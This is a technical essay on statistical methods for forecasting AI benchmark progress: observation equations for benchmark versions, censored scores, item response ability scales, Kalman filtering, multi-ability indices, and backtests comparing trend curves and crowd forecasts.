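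The audit also found that only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon, which is a problem for forecasters who want to relate progress to computing power. Companies with closed models often do not publish compute figures, and none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a METR horizon.

### Putting the instrument into the model

A forecaster can include a change of version in the observation equation:

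y_t = a_v + b_v × x_t + ε_t

Here x_t is the ability at date t, y_t is the score in logits or the logarithm of the horizon, and v is the version of the benchmark. The constants a_v and b_v are the version's level shift and stretch. For the original version, a_v is 0 and b_v is 1. With a fixed curve, x_t is the value of the curve at date t, and the forecaster estimates a_v and b_v together with the curve's constants.

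A one-logit jump in ability raises all later scores on every version, whereas a level shift that makes the new version one logit easier raises scores only on that version and leaves the forecast for the old one unchanged. But if the version changes between one model and the next, and nobody tests any model on both, the two explanations fit the data equally well. One model tested on both versions is enough to estimate the level shift a_v if the stretch b_v is 1, and estimating the stretch as well takes at least two. With no such model, the forecaster has to use a prior for a_v, and the uncertainty in that prior carries over into every later estimate of ability.

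Some changes need a different ceiling. Suppose the makers of a benchmark correct its answer key, so that the highest attainable score rises from 94% to 99%. The observation equation for a score p is then

p_t = K_v / (1 + e^(−x_t)) + ε_t

where K_v is the ceiling of version v. A model with an ability of 3 logits scores 89.5% before the correction and 94.3% after it. A model with an ability of −1 gains only 1.3 points, so a single level shift would be wrong for one of them.

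Near the limit of a test, the main change is that the variance of ε_t grows. METR's intervals imply a standard deviation of 0.44 doublings for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.54 for Opus 4.5 and 0.93 for Opus 4.6, if the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale. For a prediction with a variance of 0.2, the Kalman gains are 0.51, 0.41 and 0.19. The estimate should therefore move about half of the way towards a surprising result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only about a fifth of the way for Opus 4.6. With a fixed curve, weighting each point by the inverse of its variance has a similar effect.

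These intervals overstate how much the errors differ between models. METR explains that they describe the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, whereas all models on a version face the same tasks. The shared part of the error belongs in a_v. If the forecaster treats all of it as independent noise in each measurement, the estimate will respond too slowly to a real change of pace.

### Values known only to exceed a limit

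A measurement is *censored* if the forecaster knows only that it lies above or below some limit. A perfect score is an example, since the model may be barely able to pass the hardest question or may be able to pass far harder ones. GPT-2's score of 0% on FrontierMath is censored from below.

Recording a suite's measurement limit as a model's true horizon creates a false plateau. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months, going from 4 hours to 8, 16, 32 and 64, but the suite cannot measure horizons above 16 hours. If the forecaster enters 4, 8, 16, 16 and 16, a straight line fitted to the logarithms gives a doubling time of eight months. A logistic curve fitted to the same values would have a ceiling close to 16 hours. Leaving out the last two values gives the right doubling time here, but with noisy data it would keep results near the limit only when they happened to be low.

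The standard solution is to use a different likelihood for censored points. An ordinary measurement contributes the probability density at its value, while a censored one contributes the probability that the value lies beyond the limit:

P(y > c) = 1 − Φ((c − m)/s)

where c is the limit, m is the model's prediction, s is the standard deviation of the prediction error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A curve that predicts values well above c pays no penalty, and one that stays below c does.

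In a state-space model, a censored result changes the estimate much only if it is surprising. Suppose the prediction and the measurement each have a variance of 0.5 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, and a new model's horizon is known only to exceed 16 hours. The result raises a prediction of 16 hours to 21, but raises a prediction of 64 hours only to 65. Entering the result as exactly 16 hours would have cut the 64-hour prediction to 32.

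Censored data put only a lower limit on the growth rate. After several results above 16 hours, doubling times of four months and two months may fit equally well, so the forecast interval should widen upwards until harder tasks are available. If evaluators skip a model because their tasks are too easy for it, the missing result is also a censored observation.

A model measured at 20 hours may really have a horizon of 12, so METR's 16-hour limit is not strictly censoring. When METR publishes an interval, a forecaster can enter the estimate with a large variance, which uses more of the information than censoring it would. Censoring is better when a model passes almost every task and the fitted curve gives no usable upper bound.

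### From benchmarks to the workplace

Even a well-measured benchmark may be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam compared benchmark-based horizons with internal horizons from an OpenAI report on research acceleration and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones.

Naam also used the frontier estimate for 1 September 2026, 26.7 hours. It is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. These larger ratios reflect both the difference between kinds of work and the difference between the leading model and each company's own. For *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI soon speeds up its own development, the ratios were 111 and 114.

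A gap like this is not surprising given how METR designs its tasks. The tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria, and require no knowledge of a particular company or codebase. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automated test checks it. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Faisal writes that OpenAI acknowledges the gap in its own data between checkable and judgment-heavy work.

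Naam lists three objections from readers: the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some workplace tasks may be impossible.

The conversion from the index to a horizon is rough, but it would have to be very wrong to explain the gap. When the index launched, 5 index points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a factor of 33 is about 25 points, which is almost the whole rise in the frontier series from the first reasoning model in September 2024 to June 2026.

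If Anthropic is ahead, that could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, but it cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare a company's models with the same models' performance inside that company.

Impossible tasks are a more serious objection because the comparison uses 80% reliability. Suppose some share of workplace tasks would fail whatever the model did, for example because the request was contradictory or the agent lacked access to a file. With β = 0.6, a share of 10% makes the 80% horizon 2.2 times shorter, and 15% makes it 5 times shorter. At 19% it is 32 times shorter, which would account for nearly the whole gap for OpenAI. Above 20%, no 80% horizon exists. Impossible tasks would affect a comparison of 50% horizons much less.

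However, a constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the internal horizon by the same factor at every date, so it would not explain the slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal horizon between June and October 2026. In the observation equation, a low value of *a* for workplace results represents the gap in level, and a value of *b* below 1 represents the slower growth. Four months of data from one company are not enough to estimate *b*, so a forecaster predicting workplace performance needs a wide prior for it.

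## Does it help to extrapolate an underlying ability instead of a score?

Extrapolating ability avoids the ceiling of a single benchmark, because ability can keep rising after AI models can solve the benchmark's hardest tasks. The forecaster estimates each model's ability from many benchmarks, extends the trend in ability, and converts the result back into scores. The forecaster no longer has to assume a ceiling on progress, but the forecast depends on the scale used for ability and on the assumption that one number can represent ability.

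### From ability to score

The conversion comes from item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. For an AI model and a benchmark, the equation is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how fast the score rises around that point. When a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, α is high, and the benchmark separates models sharply within a narrow range of ability but hardly at all outside it. A wide spread of difficulties lowers α, so the benchmark separates models less sharply but over a wider range. METR's formula for time horizons has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of task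 length as the difficulty.

Suppose ability rises by exactly 0.5 units a year. Benchmark A has a difficulty of 1.5 and a discrimination of 4, while benchmark B has a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 2.

| Year | Ability | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 98% | 27% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.5 | over 99.9% | 73% |

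Progress seems to slow on A, which gains 38 points from year 1 to year 2 and 10 from year 2 to year 3, and to speed up on B, which gains 7 points and then 15. Both columns are logistic curves in calendar time. Each curve's speed r is the benchmark's discrimination times the yearly gain in ability, which is 2 for A and 1 for B. Its inflection point comes when ability passes the benchmark's difficulty, in year 1 for A and year 4 for B. A fixed logistic curve is therefore the special case in which ability grows steadily and there is only one benchmark.

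A saturated benchmark also measures ability less precisely. In year 3, one extra point on A corresponds to 0.14 units of ability, or more than three months of progress, while a point on B corresponds to less than three weeks. *A benchmark is a sensor* treats the precision of an ability estimate as the result of a benchmark's slope, difficulty and noise.

### Ho and colleagues' estimates

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Each model had results on at least four benchmarks. The fit minimises the squared errors in the scores, with a small penalty on large constants. It uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any trend in ability over time comes from the scores.

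The equation alone does not fix the scale, because adding a constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the discriminations. The team fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

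The ability of record-setting models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this linear trend by three years gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

To make this number easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues related ability to METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

They fitted the formula to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest. It has an R² of 0.85. Most single benchmarks had a lower R², with a median of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. By this formula, 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling time of about four months, although the paper's main text gives five.

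The 2028 forecast converts to a horizon of 17 weeks of 168 hours each, or about 2,900 hours of work, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Starting from GPT-5, yearly gains of 0.45 and 0.67 units would lead to abilities of 4.00 and 4.66 after three years, which the formula converts to 2.6 and 30 weeks. The interval is therefore too narrow, because it reflects uncertainty about the past rate of progress but not error in the conversion or the chance that the rate will change. The 17-week horizon is also almost a hundred times as long as the longest task in METR's suite at the time, and a 0.1-unit increase in ability lengthens the horizon by 45%.

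A forecaster can use the ability scale to study what drives the trend, which is difficult with a series of separate benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated how much ability rises with training compute within three families of Llama models, each of which shares a training recipe. They attribute the rest of the growth to better algorithms, which add about 0.3 units a year. By that estimate, growth would slow by almost half if companies stopped increasing compute. The range for the algorithmic part is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, because the estimated effect of compute differs between the three families.

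### How well the Rosetta Stone method passed its own tests

The fitted equation reproduced known scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. A line fitted to ability up to September 2024 slightly underestimated ability in the following year, when reasoning models arrived.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect an acceleration. They simulated scores in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, then fitted two joined straight lines to the estimated abilities. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise mattered far more than the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

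However, the method reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If one period in ten contained a real doubling of pace, and the method always found it, more than three quarters of the accelerations it reported would still be false. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations and then following up with other evidence.

On the real data, it produced the April 2024 break discussed earlier, but the ratio of the two slopes was 1.95, short of the factor of 2 required for a detection. Epoch AI adds that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break, and that detecting them may need other methods. One such method is to fit a model whose slope can drift over time.

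### Benchmarks with only low scores

The two-step method can forecast scores on a benchmark that models have barely begun to solve, but the forecasts are very uncertain. If a model with GPT-5's ability of 2.65 scores 2% on a new benchmark, the benchmark could have a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 4.60, or a discrimination of 4 and a difficulty of 3.62. If ability grows by 0.55 units a year, the predicted score two years later is 16% in the first case and 62% in the second.

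The discrimination is hard to estimate here, much as the ceiling of a logistic curve is hard to estimate from early data. Earlier models don't help much, because their scores would all be close to zero under either pair of values. Ho and colleagues suspect that, for this reason, their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high. A forecaster could use information from older benchmarks of the same type, or estimate how much the tasks vary in difficulty by having people attempt a sample of them.

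### Letting ability drift

The local linear trend can replace the straight line through the estimated abilities. The combined model is

- slope: g_t = g_{t−1} + ζ_t
- ability: C_t = C_{t−1} + g_{t−1} + η_t
- score on benchmark b: y_{b,t} = L_b + (K_b − L_b) / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_t − D_b))) + ε_{b,t}

where ζ, η and ε are random errors, L_b is the score from guessing and K_b is the highest attainable score. Ability has no ceiling and its pace can change, while every predicted score stays within its benchmark's limits.

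The fit also needs a term for how far each AI model lies above or below the general trend, shared across all of that model's scores. Without it, one unusually good model's results on five benchmarks would count as five separate signs that the whole field had sped up.

The ordinary Kalman filter requires a straight-line relationship between state and observation. Because the logistic curve isn't straight, the extended Kalman filter replaces it with its tangent at the predicted ability. Suppose the predicted ability for year 3 in the earlier example is 2.50 with a variance of 0.040, and the best model then scores 35% on benchmark B. The score's measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, or a variance of 0.0009 when scores are expressed as fractions of 1.

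1. Convert the predicted ability into a score, 26.9%.
2. Find the slope of the curve at that point, α × p × (1 − p) = 2 × 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.393.
3. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one. The surprise is 0.081.
4. Calculate the gain, 0.040 × 0.393 / (0.393² × 0.040 + 0.0009) = 2.22.
5. Revise the ability to 2.50 + 2.22 × 0.081 = 2.68. Its variance falls to 0.005.

A score on the nearly saturated benchmark A, with the same measurement error, would reduce the variance only to 0.033. The filter therefore shifts weight from old benchmarks to new ones automatically.

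The tangent approximates the curve poorly where the curve bends sharply. If the model scored 90% on A instead of the predicted 98%, the tangent would imply that the predicted ability was 1.16 units too high, while the curve implies only 0.45. The tangent also makes the score look less informative than it is, so the extended filter would lower the ability estimate only to 2.29, whereas a calculation with the full curve gives about 2.15.

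Simulation avoids this approximation. The forecaster generates many possible histories of ability, along with possible difficulties and discriminations for the benchmarks, and gives more weight to those that reproduce the observed scores. The forecaster then extends each history into the future with its own random shocks and uses the equation to convert it into scores. The distribution of those scores is the forecast. This takes more computing than the filter, but the forecast reflects the uncertainty about each benchmark, and the method can treat perfect scores as censored data.

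### One step or two?

Estimating the trend and the abilities together has the drawback of pulling each ability estimate towards the trend. Suppose evaluators have run a new model on only a few tests, so the measurement variance of its ability is 0.04, while models typically deviate from the trend with a variance of 0.01. The estimate then gives the model's own scores a weight of only 20%. A model that was really 0.5 units above the trend would on average appear to be only 0.1 above it, so the combined fit would underestimate a jump until more results came in. Ho and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it ignores dates when it estimates ability, but it fits a straight line as if the abilities of well-tested and barely tested models were equally certain.

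It isn't clear whether any published index uses the full combined model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents Epoch AI's Bayesian revision of its index, whose stated benefits are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Neither requires a link between ability at one date and ability at the next. METR's update from the same month, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes a modelled index called MCI alongside the time horizons, but it is also unclear whether MCI has such a link.

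*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* does include time in an item response model, by making ability a function of release date. It fits four fixed curves, however, so the slope cannot drift in response to new results. The 95% interval for the date when the time horizon reaches 125 years of human work was June 2031 to October 2033 if ability grows linearly and July 2028 to March 2032 if it grows quadratically, although both curves fit the data equally well. Modelling an unbounded ability therefore avoids the need to estimate a ceiling, but the forecast still depends on the shape chosen for the trend.

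### Is progress in ability really linear?

Whether progress in ability is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose three successive models have abilities of 1, 2 and 3. A forecaster could replace each ability C with e^C, which gives about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The models keep the same ranking, but the straight line becomes a curve. If the forecaster also adjusts the item response equation to match, it will predict exactly the same scores on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could favour one scale over the other.

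The forecasts differ if each forecaster assumes the latest gain will repeat. The last column shows the next model's predicted score on a benchmark with difficulty 4 and discrimination 2.

| Scale | Three models so far | Next model | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 50% |
| e^C | 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 | 32.8 | 26% |

On the original scale, steps of equal size always multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, which is a practical reason to prefer that scale. But this property comes from choosing the logistic curve, and other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well. The equation also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. If the newest benchmarks have curves of a different shape, the fit will stretch or compress the top of the scale, and the trend may seem to speed up or slow down.

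Ho and colleagues' straight line is therefore a useful regularity on one scale, but it does not prove that AI improves by the same amount every year. The choice of scale changes the forecast, and the two forecasters in the table could use the next model's benchmark score to check whose forecast was closer.

### Human time as the scale

Human working time seems to offer a less arbitrary scale, because an hour means the same thing on every benchmark. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) combined it with item response theory. They used data on which AI models solved each task to estimate its difficulty, then compared the estimates with human times for METR's 170 original tasks. Difficulty rose about linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in time.

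They used this relationship to estimate how long people would take on tasks that nobody had timed exactly, including some from software engineering, machine-learning competitions and cybersecurity. They then converted the ability of the best model in each two-month window into a task length, and found that this length doubled about every six months.

That figure is close to METR's long-run estimate but only partly independent of it, because METR's tasks and human times set the scale. Liu and colleagues present it as an independent reproduction, but their theoretical argument for a linear relationship also starts from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. The R² of 0.81 is better support, because it comes from the tasks themselves.

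A strong overall correlation can still conceal a stretch where the relationship breaks down, such as the one that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Their equation is

log-odds of success = a − β × f(log of task length)

where a is the AI's ability and β is a constant. METR's approach makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline that can bend but never fall, and the same spline applies to every AI.

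The bend improved predictions for tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both of their models were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, as expected if the flat stretch is real.

If difficulty has a flat stretch, where it rises little with task length, steady growth in ability does not produce a constant doubling time. In an invented example, ability grows by one unit a year, and difficulty rises by half a unit for each doubling of task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises a quarter as fast.

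| Horizon | Time taken | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds to 2 minutes | 12 months | 6 months |
| 2 to 30 minutes | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 12 months | 6 months |

An analyst who saw only the horizons would report a dramatic acceleration followed by a slowdown, even though ability improved at a constant pace. Conversely, if the horizon's doubling time had stayed constant, ability would have almost stopped growing while the horizon went from 2 to 30 minutes.

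METR's real chart has no burst like the one in the table, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest why. They rescaled the abilities from their more detailed model and found that these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Their own time horizons, which account for the flat stretch, matched less well. METR's straight-line method may therefore be measuring general ability on these tasks and expressing it in minutes. If so, the straight trend on METR's logarithmic chart reflects fairly steady growth in ability, and the exact number of minutes is less reliable. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

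The unknown part of f, beyond about 30 hours, matters most for a forecast. If f is flat between one week and one month, horizons will rise quickly when models reach that range, but if it is steep there, horizons will stall while ability keeps growing. Noise in the human times matters less because it barely affects the doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that including this noise widened the intervals for individual horizons by only 14%.

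The time a task takes humans may also be a poor scale for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A benchmark of such tasks could still yield a consistent ability scale, but that scale would not convert neatly into hours of human work.

### When one ability is not enough

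All of these models give each AI a single ability, but companies train their AIs for different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that their equation underestimated Claude models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and overestimated several of them on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A forecast of the record on a coding test based on general ability would be too low whenever the leading company specialised in code.

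A forecaster can use factor analysis to check whether a single ability describes benchmark scores less well over time. The method estimates a few underlying quantities that account for the correlations between test scores. If the first factor explained 90% of the variation among older models but only 60% among newer ones, AI models might be becoming more specialised.

Such a fall would be weak evidence if the newer group contained only a few models. For example, four models can differ from their average in at most three independent ways, so the first factor always explains at least a third of the variation. With five benchmarks, the first factor would explain about 60% of the variation on average even if the scores were random.

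The share would also fall if the newer models were closer together in general ability. If their specialised differences stayed the same size, reducing the spread in general ability by a factor of about 2.5 would lower the share from 90% to 60%. Leading models released within a few months of each other are likely to be close in general ability.

Evidence for several abilities comes from a 2026 Bayesian extension of Epoch AI's index, which gives each model four:

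- fluid intelligence, mainly from abstract puzzles
- scientific knowledge and reasoning
- agentic capabilities, from long tasks with many steps
- performance on older question-answering tests

Each benchmark has four weights instead of a single discrimination parameter, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. This version predicted held-out scores far better than a one-ability index did. It also includes people as test-takers, whom a single scale handles badly because most people solve the puzzles easily but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions.

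The forecasts differ greatly between abilities. The best models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge by August 2026, but on fluid intelligence they were forecast to reach the level of domain experts in spring 2027. Averaging the two trends into a single index would hide this difference.

But estimating four abilities takes much more data than estimating one, and AI models have typically been tested on only about six of the benchmarks. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the fit found different sets of abilities. The team therefore had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people on every ability, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve, by more after a longer gap. The second assumption resembles a random walk with drift, although the forecasts come from a separate step that extends each ability's record at its recent pace. Even with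 both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved some of the forecast dates by years.

The fourth ability has no forecast. The tests that define it were nearly saturated by mid-2024, and nobody has run them on the leading models since.

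## Which methods have predicted later AI results best?

In published tests, forecasters have done best when they first extrapolated a general measure of ability, or when they fitted separate trends to models with and without reasoning. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of S-curves and state-space models on frontier AI scores, so the evidence for choosing between them comes from tests of other methods, forecasts based on human judgment, and comparisons on other kinds of data.

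### How a backtest works

In an expanding-window backtest, the forecaster picks a past date, fits each method to the data available then, and predicts later results. The forecaster then moves the date forward, adds the new results, and repeats the process. This test is needed because a method can fit old data closely and still predict later results poorly. For example, the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons had the smallest error in their comparison, but later horizons exceeded its ceiling.

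The table gives a small example using the 13 record-setting reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In each row, the methods use only the records up to the model in the first column to forecast the fourth record after it, which came five or six months later.

| Latest record known | Record to forecast | Actual | No change | Straight line | Random walk with drift | Latest slope | Levelling-off curve |
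|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 147.5 | 155.5 | 154.9 | 149.0 | 149.3 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 150.0 | 157.3 | 157.4 | 157.8 | 152.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 150.3 | 156.8 | 155.5 | 151.0 | 152.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 153.1 | 158.5 | 159.0 | 163.3 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 155.1 | 160.7 | 162.4 | 170.8 | 158.6 |
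| Typical miss (RMSE) | | | 7.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The straight line is a least-squares fit to all the records so far. The random walk with drift starts from the latest record and rises each day by the average daily rise since the first record. The "latest slope" method extends the line through the last two records. The levelling-off curve is K − B × e^(−ct), the shape that both the logistic and the Gompertz take near their ceilings. The ceiling, K, is estimated from the data.

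The fixed line and the random walk tied, so we can't tell from this series which kind of model is better. The curve with a free ceiling did much worse, and all five of its forecasts were too low. Its estimated ceiling was 150 in June 2025 and 184 by December, and the record in June 2026 was above three of the five ceiling estimates. Extrapolating the latest slope was no better, because the gaps between records are short and irregular.

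This small test overstates how well the line and the random walk predict. The series starts with the first reasoning model, which leaves out the 2024 break, and we know that this is the right starting point only in hindsight. The scores are also Epoch AI's 2026 estimates, which differ slightly from those a forecaster would have seen in 2025. A strict backtest would use the data available on each forecast date. The five forecasts also cover overlapping periods, so they provide less evidence than five independent tests would.

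### Scoring central forecasts and intervals

The last row of the table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so one miss of 10 points counts as much as a hundred misses of 1 point. The mean absolute error weights every point of error equally, so it suits a forecaster who doesn't mind an occasional large miss.

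Neither measure can be compared between series, because a two-point miss is small on a benchmark whose record rises by 40 points a year but large on one that is nearly saturated. Forecasters often correct for this by dividing each method's error by that of a naive forecast. In the example above, dividing by the error of the no-change forecast gives 0.25 for the straight line and 0.69 for the levelling-off curve. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026), which compares general forecasting methods, scales its errors similarly, using a naive forecast that repeats the previous season.

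Central forecasts also need intervals, because a forecaster who predicts 80% and expects to miss by 3 points is making a different claim from one who expects to miss by 20. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that land inside the intervals. About 80% of outcomes should land inside 80% intervals. Coverage alone is easy to game, though, since an interval from 0 to 100% always contains the score. The interval score therefore penalises width as well:

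score = width + (2/α) × distance of the outcome from the interval

Here α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Lower scores are better. Suppose the outcome is 80.9%. An interval of 70 to 90% scores 20, which is its width. An interval of 85 to 91% is only 6 points wide, but the outcome falls 4.1 points below it, so it scores 6 + 10 × 4.1 = 47. An interval of 0 to 100% scores 100.

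Coverage also takes many outcomes to measure. If a forecaster makes five independent forecasts with perfectly calibrated 80% intervals, there is a 33% chance that all five outcomes fall inside the intervals and a 26% chance that three or fewer do.

### Forecasting ability first

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used expanding windows to backtest six ways of forecasting benchmark scores on 38 language models from a public leaderboard. Some methods predict a score directly from a model's release date or training compute. The others use the date or compute to predict a general measure of ability, then predict the score from that measure. One ability measure is the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The other is an Elo rating, a chess-style rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer.

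Predicting scores directly from release date with a logistic curve gave a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 12.5 percentage points. Using release date to predict ability, and then ability to predict scores, lowered the error by about a third with one ability measure, to 8.2 points, and by about a quarter with the other, to 9.5 points.

The improvement may come from the extra information the two-step method has about its constants rather than from the shape of the curve, because steady growth in ability also gives a logistic curve for the score. The ability trend uses evidence from outside the benchmark, and the link from ability to score can use data from models that never set a record. The same reasoning supports the item response models behind Epoch AI's index.

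Some of the backtest's test windows covered only two months, which is short for choosing a method to forecast a year ahead. The leaderboard also measures how well models answer questions, whereas the later forecasts were about agents, which use tools to work through tasks in many steps.

Pimpale and colleagues made those forecasts by predicting Elo from release date, then agent scores from Elo. They expected the best agents to reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, by January 2026, and 66% on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. Both figures assume strong elicitation, meaning that developers put a lot of work into the prompts, tools and software around the model.

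At the end of 2025, the records were 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 82% on Cybench. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was 6 points too high, and the Cybench forecast was 16 points too low. On the logit scale the errors are 0.46 and 0.85, so the Cybench error is still almost twice as large. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out recent gains from letting models use more computing power while answering. That could explain the error on Cybench, but not the one on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was too high.

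### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

Epoch AI compared eight curves to reach its April 2026 finding that progress had sped up on three of four measures. In the formulas below, t is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Two separate lines | a + bt, with different constants for reasoning models | one jump and one change of pace |
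| Line with an optional break | a + bt, with at most one change of slope | constant, or one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI first made forecasts with each curve from only four or five data points. The first cutoff ranged from January 2024 for the time horizon to January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI then added one observation at a time and measured the error on the next result and on all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main forecast horizon in advance, so it could not pick the one that gave the most interesting answer.

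The two separate lines performed best across the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. A single line was best on WeirdML. Several accelerating curves also did well on each of the first three measures individually, so the comparison supports a faster pace but doesn't identify its exact form.

Epoch AI checked how stable the rankings were by removing one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data when it used daily values. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these variations counted among the best performers. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison with all major numbered releases instead of record-setting ones, and with daily values that rise gradually between records. The main conclusions held, although Epoch AI describes the stability check as approximate.

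The two lines predicted well partly because they were chosen with hindsight. The backtest on the Capabilities Index begins in June 2024, before the first reasoning model, when a forecaster had no data for a second line and no reason to expect one. Even after that model came out in September, the forecaster needed several more reasoning models to estimate the new slope. The forecaster also had to know that reasoning was the right way to divide the models. The line with an optional break doesn't require that knowledge, because its break is estimated from the scores, but it was not the most accurate method.

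None of the eight curves levels off toward a ceiling, and six of them can only keep a constant pace or speed up. The comparison therefore tested how much progress had accelerated, and it doesn't show how a logistic or Gompertz curve would have ranked. It also didn't include a state-space model. The closest is the line with an optional break, which re-estimates its latest slope at each cutoff, but it allows the slope to change only once.

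### The 2025 survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast benchmark records for the end of the year. Epoch AI later analysed the answers of 421 participants. Most were fairly new to the field, and many expected rapid progress. The table shows their median forecasts beside Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts. The last column gives the share of participants whose own 80% interval contained the outcome.

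| Benchmark | Record at the time of the survey | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Actual, end of 2025 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60, then 0.61 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |

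Where the table gives two records, the second includes o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. RE-Bench scores use a scale where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a human expert, rather than percentages.

The statistical method and the crowd made almost the same forecasts on the two benchmarks they shared, and on each benchmark they erred in the same direction. The statistical forecasts were slightly more accurate on both, but two benchmarks are far too few to rank the methods. The similarity suggests that both relied on the same recent trend.

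Some participants forecast high scores on SWE-bench Verified because they thought progress was on the steep part of an S-curve. They expected the record to rise quickly from 72% to about 90%, where they thought the benchmark would saturate. It rose more slowly, to about 81%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions held scores there, because estimates put the share of errors at 5 to 10%, and models had between them solved 87% of the problems. A ceiling near 90% therefore remains plausible.

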